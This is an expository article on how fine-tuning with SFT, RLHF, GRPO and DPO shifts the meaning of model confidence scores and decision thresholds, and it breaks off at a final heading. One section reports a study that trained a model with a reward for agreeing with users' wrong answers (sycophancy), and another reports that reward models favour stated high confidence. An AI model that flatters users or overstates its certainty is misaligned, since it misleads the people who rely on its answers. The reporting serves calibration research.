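# How repeated fine-tuning changes what a model's confidence and scores mean

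## Scores, calibration and decision thresholds

When a program uses a machine-learning model to read invoices, the model returns each total or date with a confidence, a number between 0 and 1. Programs commonly accept an answer without review if its confidence is at least 0.95 and send it to a person if it is lower. Microsoft says in the documentation for Document Intelligence, its service for reading forms, that a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. The company suggests using the confidence to choose between automatic acceptance and human review.

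The arrangement saves labour as long as answers scored 0.95 are right 19 times in 20. But developers retrain and replace their models, and a new version can assign 0.95 to answers that are right only 80% of the time. The receiving program cannot detect this change, so it keeps applying the same 0.95 threshold.

### Four kinds of score

Here, a score is any number a model outputs that someone reads as a measure of correctness, quality or risk. Four kinds are relevant.

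The *answer probability* is the probability a language model assigns to an answer y given an input x. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · …, usually with a correction for length, because a longer answer has more factors below one. The product is the probability of the text, which is different from the probability that the text is true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that even for multiple-choice questions, the answer probability depends on which tokens one counts as the answer.

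A *stated confidence* is a number the model writes out, such as "I am 80% sure". The model generates it like any other text, and it may not match the answer probability.

A *reward-model score* comes from a separate model trained on comparisons in which people preferred one response to another. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classifies these scores as ordinal, meaning that a higher score should indicate a better response, but a score of 3.2, for example, is not a probability.

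The remaining kind of score is a grade given to content. A safety classifier produces a *risk score* for how likely or severe a harm is, and a language model acting as a judge gives a *rating* on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10.

Answer probabilities, stated confidences and risk scores that estimate likelihood are all meant to be probabilities. People also set thresholds on reward-model scores, severity grades and ratings, which are not meant to be probabilities.

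### The stages of training

In *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Training lowers the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. The model learns to answer as the examples do.

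In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people choose. The language model then generates responses, and training makes those with high reward-model scores more probable.

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Training makes responses that pass the check more probable.

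Each time a developer fine-tunes the current version of a model, the model goes through another *round*. Reward models, safety classifiers and judges also go through rounds.

### What a score means

The meaning of a score can be written as a function:

m(s) = P(event | score = s).

For the invoice reader, the event is that the extracted value is correct, so m(0.95) is the share of values scored 0.95 that are correct. For a risk score, the event might be that a message is harmful. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly more general form of the same function, the expected correctness at each score, where correctness can also be a grade between 0 and 1. This form suits ratings and reward-model scores, for which m(s) is the average true quality of items scored s.

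The function m is specific to one model version and one population of inputs. *Score drift* is a change in m, and a change in either the model or the inputs can cause it. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) kept the model and its confidence scorer fixed and found that answers above the same threshold were less accurate on new sets of questions.

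Drift covers more than a probability becoming less accurate. If responses with a reward-model score of 3.2 used to satisfy users 70% of the time and now satisfy them 55% of the time, the meaning of 3.2 has drifted, even though nobody treated it as a probability. A model's confidence also drifts when it becomes better calibrated, and a threshold tuned to the old values will then be too high or too low.

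### Calibration and discrimination

A score meant as a probability is *calibrated* if m(s) = s at every value, so, for example, 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its numerical values. A small invented example shows how much calibration and discrimination can differ. Two successive versions of a model answer the same 200 questions, giving the same answers with different confidence.

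| Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence, old version | Confidence, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size. For the new version this gives

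ECE = (100/200)·|0.80 − 0.95| + (60/200)·|0.60 − 0.60| + (40/200)·|0.40 − 0.30| = 0.075 + 0 + 0.020 = 0.095.

The old version's ECE is zero. The new version's ECE understates the error for a program with its threshold at 0.95, because ECE averages over all bins and the program acts only on the top one, where the gap is 0.15.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it can be zero for a model that simply reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Dey and colleagues describe a model that is 80% confident in everything and right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, even though anyone who looked at the questions could predict the failures.

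The *Brier score* is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Roitman gives the example of an email that is spam with probability 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. Log loss is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. A forecast of 0.99 for something that fails to happen gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and about 4.6 under log loss.

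The Brier score also splits into parts, in a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty.

The reliability error is the calibration gap, squared and averaged over the bins. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so it is a measure of discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, here 66%. The new version in the table has a Brier score of 0.013 − 0.024 + 0.224 = 0.213, and the old version has 0 − 0.024 + 0.224 = 0.200, so the whole difference comes from the reliability error.

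The standard measure of discrimination is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Both versions in the table score 0.68.

If fine-tuning replaces every score s with h(s), where h is strictly increasing, and leaves the answers unchanged, AUROC stays the same but calibration can change. AUROC depends only on how right and wrong answers rank against each other, and h preserves that ranking because h(s₁) > h(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂. For calibration, let m(s) be the fraction of answers with score s that are right. The answers that used to score s now score h(s) and are right just as often, so m_new(h(s)) = m_old(s). If the old score was calibrated, these answers are still right with frequency s, so the calibration error at that point is |h(s)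 − s|. An evaluation that reports only AUROC will therefore miss this change.

Alves and Vermeersch measured both calibration and discrimination on a small open model with two billion parameters, which answered 10,705 questions, nearly all about short passages of text. When the model was asked to state its confidence along with each answer, its ECE was fairly low, at 0.07, but its AUROC was only 0.57. The stated confidences clustered near the model's overall accuracy and carried almost no information about which answers were wrong. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state had a worse ECE, 0.22, but a much better AUROC, 0.88. Fitting a two-parameter logistic curve to the classifier's scores reduced the ECE to 0.006 and did not change the AUROC. This kind of miscalibration is easy to correct if someone has labelled answers and knows that the scores need correcting, but poor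 discrimination has no comparable fix, because rescaling the scores adds no information. These results come from only one model, and a larger one may well state its confidence better.

### Where a threshold of 0.95 comes from

The threshold follows from two prices. Let an accepted error cost L and a human review cost c, and let q be the probability that the answer is correct. Accepting costs (1 − q)L on average. If the reviewer always gets it right, review costs c. Acceptance is at least as cheap when (1 − q)L ≤ c, which means

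q ≥ 1 − c/L.

With L = 100 and c = 5, the threshold is 0.95, where both options have an expected loss of 5 per answer.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a version of the threshold rule that allows for reviewer error. If a fraction r of reviewed answers is still wrong, review is cheaper only when q < 1 − r − c/L. A reviewer who leaves 2% of answers wrong lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.93. No single threshold suits every field of a document, because errors in different fields have different costs. If review costs the same for both fields and leaves no errors, the threshold is 0.995 for a field where an error costs 1,000 and 0.75 for one where it costs 20.

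In Roitman's version of the rule, one acts when the probability of being right is at least the loss from a wrong action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one. Accepting a right answer avoids the loss of 5 from review, and accepting a wrong one loses 95 more than review would, so the threshold is again 95/(95 + 5) = 0.95.

The costs used to set the threshold are estimates. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) studies content moderation in which a program either accepts a language model's label or escalates it. It calculates the cost of review as the reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly wage, and the cost of an error as the projected business lost when customers leave because of uncaught mistakes. The wage is much easier to know than the lost business, and uncertainty about either makes the threshold uncertain.

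These calculations use q, the true probability of being right, but the program has only s. It can use s in place of q if m(s) = s, or at least if m crosses 0.95 at the threshold. If answers scored 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, accepting one costs 0.20 × 100 = 20 on average instead of 5. In the table above, both versions give the same answers. Under the old version, no answer reaches 0.95, so people review all 200, for a total cost of 1,000. Under the new version, the program accepts 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and sends the other 100 to review, for a total cost of 2,000 + 500 = 2,500.

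Underconfidence is less costly than overconfidence, and its main effect is a longer review queue. If a model gives 0.90 to answers that are right 97% of the time, the operator pays 5 for a review where acceptance would have cost 3 on average. At these prices, an unnecessary review wastes at most 5, while a mistaken acceptance can cost 95 more than a review.

The money saved by making scores match probabilities varies from case to case and can be modest. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) is a tutorial on Laya, a model that returns a decision and a probability without writing text. The tutorial sets the cost of accepting a wrong answer at 1, so accepting every answer costs 0.306 per item. Applying a single cut-off to recalibrated scores instead of the published ones saved at most 0.028 per item.

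### Shift, reordering and collapse

The two versions in the table rank the answers alike. A new version can also change the ranking, or almost cease to rank at all. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, who studied the ratings of research proposals before and after the replacement of the judging model by its successor, put the possibilities into one formula. The score that version v gives to an object x is

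s_v(x) = g_v(w_v·z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) is a list of underlying assessments of the object, such as the soundness, evidence and novelty of a proposal. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, b_v is a constant, and g_v is an increasing function that turns the weighted sum into a number on the scale.

A *shift* is a change in b_v. It moves every weighted sum by the same amount, so the objects keep their order. An increasing function therefore converts old scores into new ones, and anyone who knows that function can also use it to convert the threshold.

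A *reordering* comes from a change in the direction of w_v, that is, in the relative weight of the criteria. For example, suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 6.5 for both. With weights of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, the totals are 6.8 and 6.5, and the first proposal leads. Swapping the weights changes the totals to 5.2 and 6.5, so the second leads. No increasing function of the old score can produce the new order. Zhang and Yang prove that an increasing conversion exists if the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones. They also prove that otherwise at least one pair must change places, provided the objects are varied enough.

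A *collapse* happens when g_v goes flat over the range that matters, so that most objects receive the same value regardless of their merits. The judge may still write a detailed and sensible critique of each object. A model in Zhang and Yang's study did so while giving 93% of proposals an identical score. If every object receives the same value, m at that value is the overall rate of the event. If a third version of the model in the table gave 0.95 to all 200 answers, the program would accept all of them, 66% would be right, and the average cost would be 34 per answer. Stated confidence can be nearly this coarse even in a single version of a model. The model that Alves and Vermeersch questioned used 8 distinct values for its 10,705 answers, and no threshold on those values picked out a set that was 90% correct.

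Cases can be reordered without any score drift. Because m is an average, two versions can each be right on 80% of the answers they score at 0.95 and yet give that score to different answers. The meaning of 0.95 and the expected cost per acceptance are then unchanged, but individual cases have crossed the threshold. An applicant whose file was accepted last month may now be sent to review. Detecting this requires comparing the two versions item by item.

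The formula is an idealisation, as Zhang and Yang acknowledge. Nobody observes z(x), so the data can show which kind of change took place but not which weights changed. Real models may not combine their criteria linearly. The formula also assumes that both versions assess the object identically and differ only in how they turn the assessment into a number. But for two of the three pairs of models in the study, most large score changes were accompanied by a different list of defects. If the assessments themselves change, there is even less basis for converting old scores into new ones.

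## How reward-based training changes answer probabilities

Pre-training tends to leave a language model with well-calibrated answer probabilities, and training on rewards tends to push those probabilities towards 0 and 1. Much of the difference comes from what each kind of training optimises.

Take a set of questions that a model cannot tell apart, each with the possible answers A and B. A is right on 70% of them and B on 30%. Because the questions look alike to the model, it has to give A the same probability p on all of them, and its average log loss is

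−0.7·log p − 0.3·log(1 − p).

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and a model gives it probability p. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, the expected loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 1.39 at p = 0.99. Training that lowers the log loss therefore moves p towards the proportion of the time that A is right.

### From tokens to meanings

The argument applies directly when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Open questions are harder. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different sequences of tokens, and the pre-training loss takes no account of their common meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether calibration extends to meanings anyway. They add up the probabilities of all texts y that express the same answer k:

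P(k | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y that means k.

The largest of these sums is the model's semantic confidence, estimated as the share of 50 sampled responses to a question that give the most common answer. If a model is semantically calibrated, then, for example, the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the responses.

Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on a simple adjustment. Suppose the model multiplies the probability of every wording of its top answer by e^τ, then rescales all probabilities to sum to one. On questions where its confidence is c and its top answer is right with frequency a, the log loss changes at the rate c − a as τ increases from zero. If the model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, the rate is 0.1, so a slightly negative τ lowers the loss. If c = a, no such adjustment helps. The researchers prove that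 a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its log loss, even if τ can vary with the confidence.

The proof does not show that real models reach this state. To conclude that they do, the theory assumes that pre-training makes every easy improvement, which is plausible but informal. The argument also requires the adjustment to be easy to learn. A model that writes one token at a time has to start shifting probability towards or away from an answer at the first token, so it must be able to predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes anything. A model probably can do this when asked for the capital of France, but probably can't when the question requires a long calculation.

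The theory also covers supervised fine-tuning, because it uses the same loss, but not RLHF, training on verifiable rewards, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Models trained with these methods may still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics questions and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many of the models with further training were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pre-trained model, one with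 supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

Like reward training, step-by-step reasoning can disturb calibration. The pre-trained models became underconfident when they reasoned this way before answering mathematics questions. On easy problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the responses. The theory applies only to questions like those in the training data, so it does not predict calibration on questions about popular misconceptions, for example.

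### The reward objective

Now train the model on the same A and B questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7·p + 0.3·(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4·p.

This increases linearly with p, so its maximum is at p = 1, and the objective has no term that keeps p at 0.7. Training does improve what it rewards, since the accuracy of sampled answers rises from 0.58 at p = 0.7 to 0.70 at p = 1. But a program that always takes the most probable answer gets A in both cases and is still right 70% of the time, while the confidence attached to that answer rises from 0.70 to 1.

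Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so some optimal solution puts all the probability on a single response (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*). The paper states this as a property of every optimal solution, but its appendix shows that spreading probability in any proportions over equally rewarded responses earns the same expected reward. An optimal model can therefore keep several wordings of the right answer, but it puts no probability on an answer with a lower expected reward, such as B.

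This causes overconfidence only where the model remains uncertain. If the model could distinguish the A questions from the B questions, the reward would push the probability of the right answer to 1 each time, which would be calibrated.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for verifiable rewards, creates this pressure in a concrete way. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response gets an advantage,

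advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. In the example, A has a positive advantage on 70% of the questions and a negative advantage of the same size on the other 30%. Overall, training therefore raises the probability of A until the groups contain only A.

### The effect of a KL penalty

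Developers often restrain reward training with a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of the round. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's own responses. Training then maximises

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where r(y) is the expected reward of response y and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives

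π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

For two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). In the example, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, which differ by 0.4, and the odds start at 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. A is still right 70% of the time after training, but the model gives it a higher probability. With β = 0.4, the odds grow by a factor of e to 6.34, and the probability of A becomes 0.86. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e⁴ to 127, and the probability becomes 0.99.

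The reward in this example contains no error. It pays for right answers and for nothing else, and the reference model is perfectly calibrated. The same calculation for other levels of initial confidence gives:

| Probability before training, and share right | After training, β = 0.4 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |
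| 0.90 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |

The trained model assigns a probability of about 0.95 to answers that are right 80% of the time when β = 0.4, and to answers that are right 62% of the time when β = 0.1. Another round of training that used the sharpened model as its reference would multiply the odds again.

The KL-penalised optimum has the same form as the adjustment in the theory of semantic calibration, with τ = (2p − 1)/β, where p is the probability of the top answer. A calibrated model already has the lowest log loss that such adjustments can reach, so any nonzero τ raises its log loss and moves its confidence away from its accuracy.

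In this idealised case, the new confidence is an increasing function of the old one, so a fitted curve could in principle undo the change. Real training may not follow this pattern, because it changes the answers as well as their probabilities, and it can sharpen the probabilities more for some kinds of question than for others.

DPO has a similar result by a different method. It uses the formula above in reverse, treating β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y, and fits the differences between these rewards to the preferences in the data. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO maximises the likelihood of preferences rather than of answers. Suppose the training pairs compare answers A and B, and A is preferred 70% of the time. The best fit gives a calibrated prediction, a 0.7 chance that A is preferred, but achieving that fit multiplies the model's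 odds of answering A by exp(0.85/β). With β = 0.05, the value Xie and colleagues used, the probability of A at the optimum is indistinguishable from 1.

These optima are a better guide to the direction in which training pushes answer probabilities than to how far it pushes them. Training stops well before reaching them, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the scale of the reward, so one cannot plug the training value of β directly into the formula. In several of the experiments below, the researchers set the penalty's coefficient to zero or close to it, so the penalty had little or no effect.

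### Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO compared

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that pre-trained models could have calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and that calibration improved with model size. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included calibration plots from before and after RLHF, and the model was visibly less calibrated afterwards. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reward because it reflects every change made between the two versions of the model.

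Xie and colleagues came closer to isolating it. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Each copy received the same data, 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks, for 1,600 steps. On tasks with fixed labels they took the probability of the chosen label and divided it by the total for all permitted labels. On open questions they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The averages over the seven tasks were:

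| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning did much better than GRPO and DPO on both calibration and discrimination. Compared with the starting model, though, GRPO and DPO both lowered the calibration error (ECE), and only DPO reduced the average AUROC, the measure of discrimination. These averages fit poorly with the abstract's claim that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence.

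This is partly because Qwen3 models had already gone through reinforcement learning before release, so the experiment applied more reward training to a model that earlier reward training had probably made more confident. Xie and colleagues sorted the starting model's answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. After supervised fine-tuning, average confidence in the ten groups ran from 0.61 to 0.99 and accuracy from 58% to 99%.

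When probabilities are this concentrated, moving a confidence threshold changes few decisions. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Xie and colleagues looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a look-up from 25% to 31% with the starting model, and from 2% to 84% with the fine-tuned one.

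Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, then tested them on two datasets for each task, one of which was not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision. Supervised fine-tuning gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, the ECE was 0.299 before training, 0.074 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.244 after GRPO. GRPO gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning in all but one combination.

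This comparison mixes two differences. The GRPO models reasoned before deciding, and the supervised models gave the decision straight away. The probability of a decision token after reasoning is P(answer | question, reasoning), which can be close to 1 for every piece of reasoning even when different attempts lead to different answers. The probability of the answer given only the question is the average over possible lines of reasoning:

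P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question)·P(answer | question, reasoning).

Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the models before any fine-tuning. In 95% to almost 100% of responses, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that ended in a different decision, the model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability near 1. The reasoning therefore mostly determines the decision token. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of those gave the decision a moderate probability.

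Part of the overconfidence in this study therefore comes from measuring confidence at the decision token, which doesn't reflect disagreement between lines of reasoning. Sampling many answers, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, would capture that disagreement.

### When better accuracy hides overconfidence

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. So

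change in ECE = change in average confidence − change in accuracy.

Training that makes a model both more accurate and more confident lowers the ECE as long as accuracy rises faster. In Xie and colleagues' BoolQ results, GRPO raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and average confidence only from 0.994 to 0.997, so the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.120. But after training, the least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 0.97, and only 60% of them were right.

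The figures from Yaldiz and colleagues fit the same explanation. On CommonsenseQA, GRPO raised the accuracy of the three models by 6.2, 4.9 and 3.3 points and lowered their ECE by 5.5, 4.0 and 2.0 points. If the models were overconfident in every confidence bin before and after training, each model's average confidence rose by about one point.

Accuracy gains do not explain every such improvement. In Xie and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA without documents, GRPO barely changed accuracy (54.2% before, 54.4% after), but ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869. The training data included judging whether an answer was right, and GRPO seems to have improved that judgement while keeping the probabilities extreme. For the 40% of answers in which the model was least confident, it gave "Yes" a probability of 0.000, although between 14% and 30% of those answers were right.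 Reward training can therefore also make a model severely underconfident when it is asked whether its answer was correct.

A program that accepts answers above a confidence threshold benefits from the gain in accuracy as long as its inputs resemble the test questions. If nearly every answer scores above 0.95, a more accurate model makes fewer errors per accepted answer. The benefit disappears on inputs where accuracy has not improved, because confidence can be just as high there.

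### Confidence during GRPO training

Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence as they trained it on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, using GRPO with no KL penalty. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The paper defines its token-based confidence as the product of the probabilities of all tokens in the response, but the reported figure is more likely an average per token. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a product of 0.88 would require an average token probability of about 0.9999, which is hard to believe for a model working through competition problems. If the figure is an average, the rise shows that the whole response, including the reasoning, became more predictable, and it is weaker evidence of a change in the probability of the final answer.

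The calibration results are mixed. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and with token-based confidence, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and the ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues argue that the higher accuracy hides a loss in calibration, because the positive calibration error, which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition, this error is part of the ECE and cannot exceed it, but both published values do. They must therefore come from a different calculation, probably an average over only the items in overconfident bins. If so, calibration in those bins became worse on average even though the overall error fell.

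The AUROC is independent of this problem. It fell from 0.796 to 0.749 on mathematics, which suggests that confidence became less informative as well as higher. But GRPO raised the AUROC on each of three code-writing benchmarks, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788. GRPO therefore does not consistently reduce discrimination.

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration once a model is overconfident. In an idealised training step that raises accuracy, average confidence changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and confidence, so it rises if the model's more confident responses are right more often. But the proof assumes that the accuracy confidence should match stays fixed. Accuracy rises in the same step, at a rate equal to the variance of correctness, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widens only if the covariance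 is larger than that variance.

For a question that the model gets right half the time, the variance of correctness is 0.25. When confidences are as tightly clustered as they were at the start of this experiment, the covariance can be at most about 0.04. The gap should therefore narrow at first on the training questions, which agrees with the falling ECE. It can still widen on new questions if the higher confidence carries over to them but the higher accuracy does not. It can also widen because training sharpens the token probabilities themselves, which the idealised step leaves out.

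### A test with a sycophantic reward

The rewards described so far were for correct answers, but *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested a reward for agreeing with wrong ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user believes. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on prompts that proposed a wrong answer to a factual question. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for doing neither, plus a smaller bonus for words such as "definitely". Training ran for 750 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.1. Sahoo then measured the probabilities the model gave to the four options on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

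Calibration barely changed, despite the paper's title. The ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after neutral supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and 0.103 after the sycophantic training. In a permutation test, the sycophantic model's ECE did not differ significantly from that of the original model (p = 0.38) or the neutral one (p = 0.41). Accuracy went from 55.6% to 54.9%, so better accuracy cannot have hidden a loss of calibration.

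The result is weak evidence that such a reward is harmless. Each ECE has a 95% confidence interval about 0.05 wide, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Sahoo estimates that confirming a difference as small as the observed one would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. The training may also have been too mild. GRPO can reward agreement only when the model produces it, and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo checked beforehand. The reward also applied to free-text replies to a user with an opinion, while the test measured probabilities on option letters for questions where nobody had suggested an answer. A model could become much more agreeable in conversation without any change in those probabilities.

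## How training changes the confidence a model states

A model generates a stated confidence such as "90%" token by token, like the rest of its response. During pre-training, the log loss compares a number only with the one that appears in the text, so the model learns which numbers people write after which claims. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this teaches a model how people talk about confidence but not how often confident people are right. That claim may be too strong, because confident people in the training text are probably right more often than hesitant ones. But pre-training doesn't check the stated number against whether the model's own answers are correct.

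Later training changes these numbers considerably. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model for the probability that it was correct. The ECE of the stated percentages was higher after instruction tuning for all six models, and the average rose from 0.39 to 0.61. The errors are this large partly because three of every four options are wrong, and the models gave many of the wrong ones high confidence. Instruction tuning involves several kinds of training, so the increase can't be attributed to a particular kind from this comparison.

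### Reward models that favour high confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that the reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to responses that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added a line to each response with a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low, and an instruction to each prompt explaining the scale.

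When two responses differed only in the added line stating confidence, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence one higher. This happened with both the better and the worse responses. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the models scored the worse one higher much more often than they did without the added lines.

Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to the score of any response that ends with "confidence: 10" instead of "confidence: 5", and the weight of the KL penalty, β, is 0.1. According to the formula for training with a KL penalty, training then multiplies the odds of 10 against 5 by e³, or about 20, whether or not the answer is right. A model that used to write the two numbers equally often after a doubtful answer now writes 10 about 95% of the time.

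Leng and colleagues also trained two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm widely used for RLHF. They tested the models on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They report that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their results for Llama3-8B, the calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of the 12 tests, often because accuracy rose. For Mistral-7B, most changes in ECE were smaller than 0.02.

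Calibration worsened when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model was scoring the stated confidence too. Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than before training in 9 of the 12 tests. In three tests, the AUROC was exactly 0.5 and the ECE equalled the error rate, as would happen if the model stated full confidence in every answer.

Another comparison suggests that the reward model is the cause. The researchers kept the same prompts but retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence only on the better responses. Llama3-8B then had a lower ECE in all six tests without step-by-step reasoning, for example 0.121 instead of 0.222 on CommonsenseQA. A reward model that does little harm in one round of training can therefore do a lot in the next if the developer adds prompts that ask for confidence.

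### Rewards for correct answers alone

A reward for correctness alone does not make the stated number accurate either. Suppose a model writes an answer y and then a confidence c, and receives 1 if y is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

P(y is right | question),

which does not depend on c. A model that writes "99%" after every answer earns as much as one that writes the true probability.

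The reward puts no systematic pressure on the stated confidence c. Rewarding a right answer followed by "99%" makes "99%" more probable, but rewarding a right answer followed by "60%" makes "60%" more probable in the same way, and wrong answers make the numbers that follow them less probable. For any given answer, these effects cancel on average over the numbers the model might write. The stated confidence can still change by chance or because the model uses the same parameters to write its answers.

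Training can change what a stated confidence means even when the model keeps stating the same number. Suppose a model states 70% for a group of questions and gets 70% of them right. If training raises its accuracy on them to 85% and it still states 70%, then m(0.70), the accuracy of answers stated at 70%, has risen from 0.70 to 0.85. The model is now underconfident on these questions, and a program that sends answers below 0.80 to review will send all of them, although it could now accept them.

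### How GRPO distorts an honest reward

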